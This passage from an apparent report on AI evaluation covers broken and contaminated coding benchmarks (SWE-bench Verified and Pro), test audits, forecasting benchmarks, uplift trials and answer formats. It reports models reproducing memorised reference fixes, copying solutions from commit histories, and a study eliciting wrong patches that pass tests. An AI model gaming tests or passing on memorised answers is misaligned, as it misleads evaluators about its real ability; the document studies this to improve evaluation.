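To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced a reference fix or exact details of a task description at least some of the time. GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django login fix from a fragment of the issue, but I wouldn't put much weight on that example, because a fix this short may be easy to reinvent. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for wrong patches that would pass the tests,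 without showing it the reference fix. Of the patches that passed, 31% were the reference fix. Reinvention is a less likely explanation for Gemini's result, because it reproduced the description and fix of another Django task, including line numbers, from little more than the task's ID.

When a hidden test rejects most correct solutions, a model that saw the expected solution in training can still pass, as it can with a faulty answer key. Such tasks measure exposure to the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

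### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and 731 of the tasks are public, according to Scale Labs, the company's research site. The reference fixes average 107 lines of code across four files. Where an issue was vague, Scale AI's experts added requirements to the task description instead of discarding the task, which ought to have prevented many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

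In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two reviews. In the first, AI agents inspected each repository and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before reading the agents' analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

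The reviewers agreed more about whether a task was faulty than about what the fault was. Their categories overlapped in 74% of the cases the agents had categorised. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so both totals leave out any faults the filter missed.

The best score on the public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even on the lower count of faults, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests would explain some of those passes. In others, the model may have memorized or copied the solution. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after it found models taking solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's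 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Four ways a task can be broken

OpenAI sorted the faults in SWE-bench Pro into four categories. Examples from the two benchmarks show how each works.

**Overly strict tests** require one particular way of solving the problem. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to make pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code, take account of type hints. The developer who did this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. If an agent gives its helper any other name, the tests stop with an import error before they check any diagrams.

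**Underspecified prompts** leave out something that the tests require. One task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one, in which a function that solves equations of the form $x^n = a$ modulo $p$ misses the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is divisible by $p$. OpenAI found that models often fixed that bug and then failed on the other two.

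**Low-coverage tests** leave part of the task unchecked. A SWE-bench Pro task from a project called flipt requires a cache, which stores results so that the program doesn't have to fetch them again. The tests check only how the cache handles errors. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

**Misleading prompts** contradict the tests, so an agent can fail a task by following the instructions. In another SWE-bench Pro task, the description says that a function takes an `Element` (one piece of a web page), but the test passes it a `Document` (the whole page).

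Low-coverage tests raise $a$, and the other three faults mostly raise $r$. The faults also need different fixes. An evaluator can fix an underspecified prompt by adding a sentence, but must rewrite the strict pyreverse test or drop the task, because telling the agent which helper function to write gives away part of the solution.

### Why a developer's tests are not a specification

A specification describes every acceptable solution, but a developer who writes tests for a pull request wants to confirm that one particular solution works. For that purpose, it is reasonable to import the solution's helper functions by name and to skip tests for mistakes the code plainly doesn't make.

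In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give an example from Django. The task is to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The password has to be text, so the reference fix converts whatever it receives to text. The developer's test uses the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five of the patches that Yu and colleagues examined left out the conversion and still passed, though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

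Maintainers and contributors often settle the details of an issue over a long discussion, as OpenAI notes, but the agent gets only the written request. The tests reflect what the discussion settled, including the wording of an error message.

### Do the audits hold up?

OpenAI sells coding agents, so it has a stake in these results. Faulty tests that reject correct patches lower its scores, and a developer whose model has stopped improving on a benchmark has a reason to blame the benchmark. OpenAI also published its findings without labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check each verdict. Ganhotra (2026) complains about this in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* and proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". But both audits embarrassed OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified and publicly recommended SWE-bench Pro, and it reported contamination in its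 own model.

Independent work supports the main finding. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check, from each task's description and tests, whether the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models flagged it, which happened for 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

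These verdicts come from model judges, but the judges were rating tests written by people, not their own work, and Aggarwal and Hu measured their error rates. On tasks with known answers, the pair of judges flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the sound ones. If the same error rates hold across SWE-bench Verified, the equation for pass rates implies that a flag rate of 23% corresponds to a true share of overspecified tasks of about 22 or 23%, so the errors nearly cancel. The known tasks were clear cases, though, and the judges probably do worse on borderline ones. SWE-bench Pro had no known sound tasks, so nobody knows how often the judges wrongly flag sound tasks there.

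Aggarwal and Hu then tested the flags by running code. They collected 2,186 patches that had failed the hidden tests of flagged tasks without breaking anything else. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests where they required details that the task descriptions had left open. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on the reference fix. Under these tests, 61% of the patches passed.

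Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. This let 29% of the failed patches pass, most of them on five tasks. The 61% therefore overstates the number of correct patches that the original tests rejected. Aggarwal and Hu treat the resulting gain of 33 to 60 tasks for each of the top 30 submissions as an upper bound. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, which makes this check less independent than it appears.

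### Scale AI's repair

Scale AI responded in October 2026 with a second version of its benchmark, built with Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, together about two thirds of the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review.

The faults closest to those OpenAI described affected 26% of the tasks, not two thirds. They were unstated requirements (141 tasks), contradictions between description and tests (15) and insufficient tests (34). For 223 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for instance to stop the harness from running a whole project's tests when a few would do. The 26% is close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent-assisted review. Scale AI had a strong incentive to defend its own benchmark, so I take this as better support for OpenAI's estimate than another audit by a model developer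 would be.

The team repaired descriptions and almost never changed the tests. If the tests required something the description left out, an engineer added it without saying how the reference fix achieved it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a solution from the new description. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. If the tests were faulty, the team usually discarded the task.

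One of these repairs involved a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample" for a folder called "Sample.app", but the description omitted the rule to remove ".app". After an engineer added the rule, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which no agent had solved before. Dan and colleagues examined 27 repaired descriptions, including 18 for tasks that every earlier set-up had failed. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18, so the missing information had evidently been the main obstacle for these tasks.

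Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the new version and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9%, so the repair left little room to rank the strongest models. Dan and colleagues added a subset of 51 hard tasks, on which systems range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but the subset doesn't separate the top four either.

Repairing task descriptions is slow even when AI does the work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. To show that a test was too strict, a model had to write an alternative fix that the tests rejected when the auditors ran them. Models still decided whether the alternative was reasonable. The usual repair was to add the missing requirement to the description, and only 184 of 588 attempts passed the final checks.

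### Adding tests that catch wrong patches

Better descriptions reduce false rejects but don't fix weak tests. One remedy is to have a language model write more tests, as *UTBoost* does. By Yu and colleagues' count, that method strengthened only 10 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while their own two-stage method strengthened about half.

The first stage looks for code that no test runs. A program traces which lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and a model writes tests for the lines that the existing tests miss. But a test can run a line without catching a mistake in it. The median function from the start of this report always runs the same lines and gives the right answer for every list of odd length, so a test that uses an odd-length list runs those lines without revealing the mistake.

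The second stage therefore uses mutation testing, which means deliberately breaking correct code to find gaps in its tests. A model alters the reference fix so that it is wrong but still passes all the tests, and a model then writes a new test that the altered version fails. In the median example, the altered version would be the function that ignores lists of even length, and the new test would be the list 1, 2, 3, 4. Other models vote on whether each altered version is really wrong, because it may be another correct solution.

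Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

New tests can also be too strict, since the model that writes them sees the reference fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of this field, reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks before the main run and found 53 with new tests tied to details of that fix. The team revised or removed those tests. Had they kept them, the new tests might not have separated models any better, because the gap between two models' scores depends on the sum of $r$ and $a$. Suppose stronger tests lower $a$ from 0.1 to zero but raise $r$ from 0.2 to 0.3. The models at 60% and 80% would then score 42%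 and 56%, still 14 points apart.

An evaluator can at least run each new test on the reference fix and discard any test that the reference fails. Rajan did this for 105 tests that a model had written to block known wrong patches, and the reference fix failed 61.9% of them. A model judge was not an adequate substitute for running the code. Execution could settle 61 of its verdicts that a test blocked a wrong patch, and 31 of those were correct.

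*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to write extra tests for patches that have already passed. The agent compares each patch with the task description and writes a test for any requirement the patch may have missed. The test counts only if the reference fix passes it, the patch fails it, and a second agent agrees that the description asks for the behaviour. Of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one such test. The figure for SWE-bench Verified was 7.6%.

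Writing tests after patches are submitted finds mistakes that nobody anticipated, but it means different patches get different tests. Yao and colleagues tried a version that takes fewer resources and runs each new test on every other patch for the same task, which is fairer in principle. The full audit confirmed only about half of this version's rejections.

These studies allow a rough estimate of $r$ and $a$ for SWE-bench Verified. The average agent in Yu and colleagues' set passed about 368 of the 500 tasks. If 73 of those passes were wrong, in line with their result, and the tests wrongly rejected 45 other patches, the median gain in Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, then 340 patches were correct and 160 were wrong. That would make $r$ about 13% and $a$ about 46%. The true solve rate would be 68% instead of the reported 74%, and a true 20-point gap between two models would be reported as about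 8 points.

I wouldn't trust these numbers beyond the first digit, because the 45 is an upper bound and the two studies may not have covered the same 30 agents. Using the 7.6% from *TestJack* instead of 19.8% lowers $a$ to about 24%, but the 10% false-accept rate in the worked example still looks optimistic. A benchmark's average score can be nearly right even when its two kinds of error hide much of the difference between models.

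### Tasks written for evaluation

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch. They can then decide what a correct solution must do, state every requirement in the description, and write tests that accept any solution that meets those requirements. New tasks are also less likely to be in the training data, at least at first.

DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 original tasks with handwritten tests, and the evidence conflicts on how well those tests catch wrong patches. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to write wrong patches that pass, it succeeded on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks, compared with 23 of 100 sampled from the repaired SWE-bench Pro. This suggests that tasks written for evaluation, like DeepSWE's, have stricter tests. But Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts on DeepSWE, compared with 29.2% on the original SWE-bench Pro.

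Rajan also checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. Most of the difference between this rate and the other study's 43.5% seems to come from what each study counts as wrong. They also used different models and attempts, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference fix on something the description mentions. Two models both classified 47 of those as wrong, and a stricter review by a model confirmed 12, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

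Running the code therefore gives similar figures in both studies, but the studies disagree about whether a difference in behaviour violates the task. That depends on how one interprets the task description, and both studies used a model to interpret it. The developers who wrote the DeepSWE tasks could narrow the range of estimates considerably by labelling a random sample of the 542 patches themselves.

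## Checking claims against later events and measured outcomes

If a question is about an event that hasn't happened yet, an evaluator can check the answer against what happens instead of writing an answer key or a set of tests. Checking a claim that a model helps people requires measuring how people do with and without it. In both cases, neither the model nor the evaluator could write the standard in advance.

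### Scoring a probability

In a forecasting test, the evaluator poses a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, and the model commits to a probability $p$ before the event. The outcome $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The usual score is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2.$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A single score is weak evidence of forecasting skill, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Evaluators therefore average scores over many questions.

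Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability $q$ but reports $p$. The score the forecaster expects is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The report $p$ appears only in the first term, which is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. The forecaster therefore expects the lowest score from reporting the probability it really holds. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks it, as this table shows for a forecaster who believes the chance is 70%:

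| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the plain distance, the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

The second term, $q(1-q)$, is the uncertainty that the forecaster can't remove. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and almost zero for tomorrow's sunrise, so a forecaster who gets easy questions will have a better average than an equally skilled one who gets hard questions. Raw Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

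### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 regularly updated questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. Epoch AI describes two types of question. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. A program generates dataset questions from databases of economic figures, share prices and armed conflicts. One might ask whether a share price will be higher on a given date than it is today. The system collects new questions and outcomes every night. Forecasters who enter at different times face different questions, so the system adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty.

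The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that superforecasters still led ForecastBench, the benchmark the institute runs, in October 2025, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081.

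By July 2026, superforecasters had lost nearly all of their lead over AI systems. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system, which has several models search for information and combines their forecasts, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions reward looking up large amounts of data.

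"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The test measured how surprising the results would be if each system were as accurate as the superforecasters. They weren't very surprising (the p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others), but a small or noisy sample can produce high p-values even when a real difference exists.

The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024, on other questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure, and that AI developers now know where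 the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them. A superforecaster quoted in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 announcement raised another objection: comparing one model's forecast with the median of a group of superforecasters is unfair to the model, because a median evens out individual mistakes.

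A live contest in which people and bots forecast the same questions avoids the extrapolation. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to establish that the professionals were better (p = 0.935). Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. The best systems therefore seem to be close to the best people on short-range questions, but there is little evidence that the systems are ahead.

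### How forecasting tests go wrong

**Small and correlated samples.** An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, but one win is weak evidence of superior skill. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that a clearly noisier forecaster would beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

More questions help less if their outcomes move together. A stock market crash, for example, could settle forty questions about share prices in one afternoon. If the scores on $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$, the average score is only as precise as it would be with

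$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With 1,000 questions and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 20.

Questions about AI itself may be an extreme case. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and the article counts this forecast among their failures. Some experts regard the misses as one big correlated error rather than many separate ones. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from historical rates, doesn't work for AI. A few years of outcomes aren't enough to show which view is right.

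**Leaked outcomes.** A live test can take months or years, so developers often backtest models by asking about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. But a model may recall the outcomes from its training data instead of predicting them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to ignore later knowledge fails because language models can't reliably identify when they learned something. The paper's method splits a model's reasoning into claims, dates each one and uses a program to admit only those that pass the date check.

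A search tool can also leak outcomes, even with a date filter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a search result about the mechanics of the US Electoral College that is relevant to the query only because of what happened on 6 January 2021. Its presence among the results is a clue, even if the page doesn't mention the event.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose an evaluator in 2026 collects old questions of the form "Will this happen by 2030?" and keeps those that already have an answer. All of their answers are "yes", since nobody can confirm a "no" before 2030, so a model can score perfectly from the test date alone. *Pitfalls* recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the evaluation. Backtests remain useful for development, because a company can rerun its bot on the same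 past event with different instructions, but a score on new questions is much stronger evidence of skill.

Checking forecasts against outcomes is slow. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a system, though a preliminary table gives results on dataset questions after about ten days. Nobody can test a model's fifty-year forecasts this way, and a model that forecasts well over weeks may not do so over decades.

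Some forecasts can't be fully checked, however long evaluators wait. A forecast of what the stock market will do if one party wins an election can't be scored if that party loses. Even if the party wins, nobody sees what the market would have done otherwise. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using the strategy game Freeciv to get around this problem. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows. The outcomes are real events within the game, but researchers still have to show that skill at forecasting them carries over to the real world.

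One Metaculus Cup question was whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development. A temporary pause or a new planning fee might or might not count. If the rules are ambiguous about such cases, the person or model that settles the question has to use judgement, and the forecaster has to predict that judgement as well as the event. Evaluators can reduce the problem by naming a source, a date and a threshold in advance. For economic statistics, they should also specify which release counts, because agencies revise their figures.

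### A laboratory trial with novices

A forecast can be checked against a single outcome, but checking a claim that a model helps people requires comparing what they achieve with it to what they would have achieved without it. A randomised controlled trial estimates this difference by randomly assigning people or tasks to the two conditions, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Researchers often call the estimated effect "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

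*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Models do well on written biology tests, but such tests can't measure whether a beginner will keep cells alive. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet only.

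Participants used the study's own devices, which blocked messaging for everyone and language models for the internet group. Coordinators mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over, so the staff who assessed them with laboratory instruments didn't know who had used a model. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began. They lowered one pass mark after the laboratory work ended, but before they learned which results belonged to which group.

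Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or having any effect in between. Two more successes in the language-model group would have given it the higher rate.

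The trial was too small because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect.

Partial progress was more informative. The language-model group did better at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

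*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies and that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes what people do. That approach is reasonable for learning where beginners get stuck, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, because a detailed description leaves the developer more room for interpretation. Recording each completed step, as Hong and colleagues did, keeps much of the detail while measuring both groups the same way.

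### Developers who felt faster and were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that compared measured time with people's own impressions. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined the tasks before the flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one job into three.

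Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they weren't bad at judging time in general. They misjudged how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, which they couldn't observe.

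Outside experts did worse, predicting a cut of 38 or 39%. The researchers paid them for accuracy under a squared-error rule with a floor of zero, and acknowledge that the floor made the rule improper. Once an error is large enough to reduce the payment to zero, a larger error doesn't reduce it further, so an expert may earn the most by ignoring unlikely extremes.

The measurement also relied partly on self-report, because developers recorded their own time on each task. However, the researchers had screen recordings too, and found a similar slowdown with other measures. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, but tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduced the estimate to 19%. The 95% interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the evidence that AI slowed developers down is stronger than the evidence for how much.

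The trial weakens any estimate of AI's value that rests on how productive people feel. The 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff came from informal Slack polls, according to Infobae. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of three times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

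### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

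Holding tasks back from a trial can hide the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves a quarter of her time overall. If she submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving, even if a fair coin flip decides which tasks she does with AI.

METR therefore thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, gives this some support. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Neither estimate covers the tasks that developers never submitted.

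METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the next design, a pilot in which all participants had AI. They were randomly assigned to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and spent eight hours making the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks and had less reason to refuse, and the program's running time was an objective score. But the pilot compares one model with another on a single task, so it can't replace the earlier estimate comparing AI with no AI.

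### When to pay for a trial

The first METR trial took about 490 hours of developers' time, which at $150 an hour comes to roughly $74,000 before any research salaries. Participants in the laboratory trial spent more than 22,000 hours there. Even that wasn't enough, because rare successes demand large groups. For a conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting a change in the success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each group needs about

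$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. To detect a doubling from 5% to 10%, that is about 430 per group, or more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

Trial results also become outdated quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and the researchers warn against using the result to estimate the worst that current models could do.

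A trial is a poor way to choose between two versions of a coding model, because developers can compare them with hidden tests the same day. It makes sense when the claim is about people and a wrong answer would have serious consequences, as with a decision to release a model that might help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. A trial can also show how well a cheap benchmark predicts real-world results. That finding may remain useful after the models in the trial are replaced, although a better model or more practised users could change the relationship.

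The designer should do the power calculation before recruiting anyone, using pessimistic success rates from a pilot. If the largest affordable sample can't distinguish between results that would lead to different decisions, the money is better spent on an outcome that more people reach, such as the number of steps completed. Forecasting tests are much cheaper because the events happen anyway, and a developer who needs a model to predict things can run these tests continuously. The main drawback is the wait for results, which the developer can shorten by collecting a new model's forecasts on the day it is ready.

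## Limits on the form of an answer

A program can score a forecast because the forecaster has to submit a number. If a model could submit a paragraph instead, the grader would have to decide what probability "a real possibility" stands for, and might be more generous to a fluent paragraph than to a clumsy one. Limiting the form of the answer removes that decision. The model can still reason at length, but only a letter, a number or a move in a game counts towards the score, so persuasive wording can't raise it.

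These limits have drawbacks. A model can guess when it is given a list of options, and a strict format can make it lose points on questions it can answer. In an interactive test, the software that enforces the limits may also withhold something the model needs, as happened in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games.

### A choice among options

In a multiple-choice test, the grader only has to compare two letters. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions, each with four options, and picks at random on the rest. It will get a quarter of the other 40% right and score 70%. With $k$ options and a true rate of $p$, the expected score is

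$$s = p + \frac{1-p}{k}.$$

This is the pass-rate equation for hidden tests with no false rejects and a false-accept rate of $1/k$, so it shrinks the gaps between models in the same way. When $k = 4$, true rates of 60% and 80% become scores of 70% and 85%.

An evaluator can solve the equation for $p$, but only by assuming that the guesses are blind. If the model can always rule out two of the wrong options, it scores 80%, and solving for $p$ gives 73% instead of 60%.

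With ten options, blind guessing raises a true rate of 60% to only 64%, but the options can contain clues that let a model do better than guess blindly. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. On MMLU, a widely used test of 57 subjects with four options per question, it got 39% right. MMLU-Pro has ten options, which lowers the rate for blind guessing from 25% to 10%, yet the trained model got 41%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and they evidently differ from the right answers in ways a model can learn. On the second version of TruthfulQA, which has only two options, the trained model got 83%.

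These figures show how much the options reveal about the answer, but a model that can read the question may not use those clues. Without special training, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw the options.

To measure the effect on real scores, Chandak and colleagues removed the options and had a second model compare each free answer with the reference answer. They tried this first on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, because ordinary software can check those answers, and its checks could serve as a standard. The table gives each method's agreement with that standard as Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

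| How the answers were graded | Agreement with the standard |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| A separate true-or-false verdict on each option | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| A model with 1.7 billion parameters, with the reference answer | 0.97 |

About 85% of the errors in the multiple-choice results were false accepts. In the last two rows, a tiny model given the answer did far better than a model hundreds of times larger without it, which is also relevant to choosing a grader.

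On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20% when the multiple-choice options were removed, and the best model got 60%. Even if the 20% is a relative fall rather than percentage points, the best model must have scored above 75% with the options. Blind guessing on the questions it missed would have raised its score from 60% to only 70%, so the options did more than allow lucky guesses. The ranking of the models also changed, which matters more to anyone using the benchmark to choose a model.

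But many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that were specific enough and had a single correct answer, they lost more than half, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers. They suggest publishing multiple-choice scores as well, because a model that does well only when another model grades its answers deserves suspicion.

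Multiple choice has smaller weaknesses that are easy to fix. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) reports that shuffling the contents of the options makes MMLU scores unstable. Anthropic lists small formatting changes, such as writing (1) instead of (A), among the challenges of using the benchmark. An evaluator can run each question with its options in several orders and average the results.

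### Short answers and word limits

Asking for one short answer instead of offering multiple choices removes any clues the choices would give. A model asked for the year of a treaty can still hedge with "1648, or possibly 1659", but the evaluator can prevent this by accepting only a single four-digit number.

When the answer is a name or phrase, a five-word limit leaves little room for alternatives or for arguments that the answer is right. A limit also helps when a model grades the answers, because model judges may reward long-winded ones, and a program can enforce the limit before grading. But some correct answers need a qualification. If a medicine is safe for adults and dangerous for infants, "yes" and "no" are both bad answers to whether it is safe, and a five-word limit tests whether the model is willing to drop the exception. In such cases, the evaluator should narrow the question (for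 example, "Is it safe for a healthy adult?") before shortening the answer.

### Making wrong answers cost something

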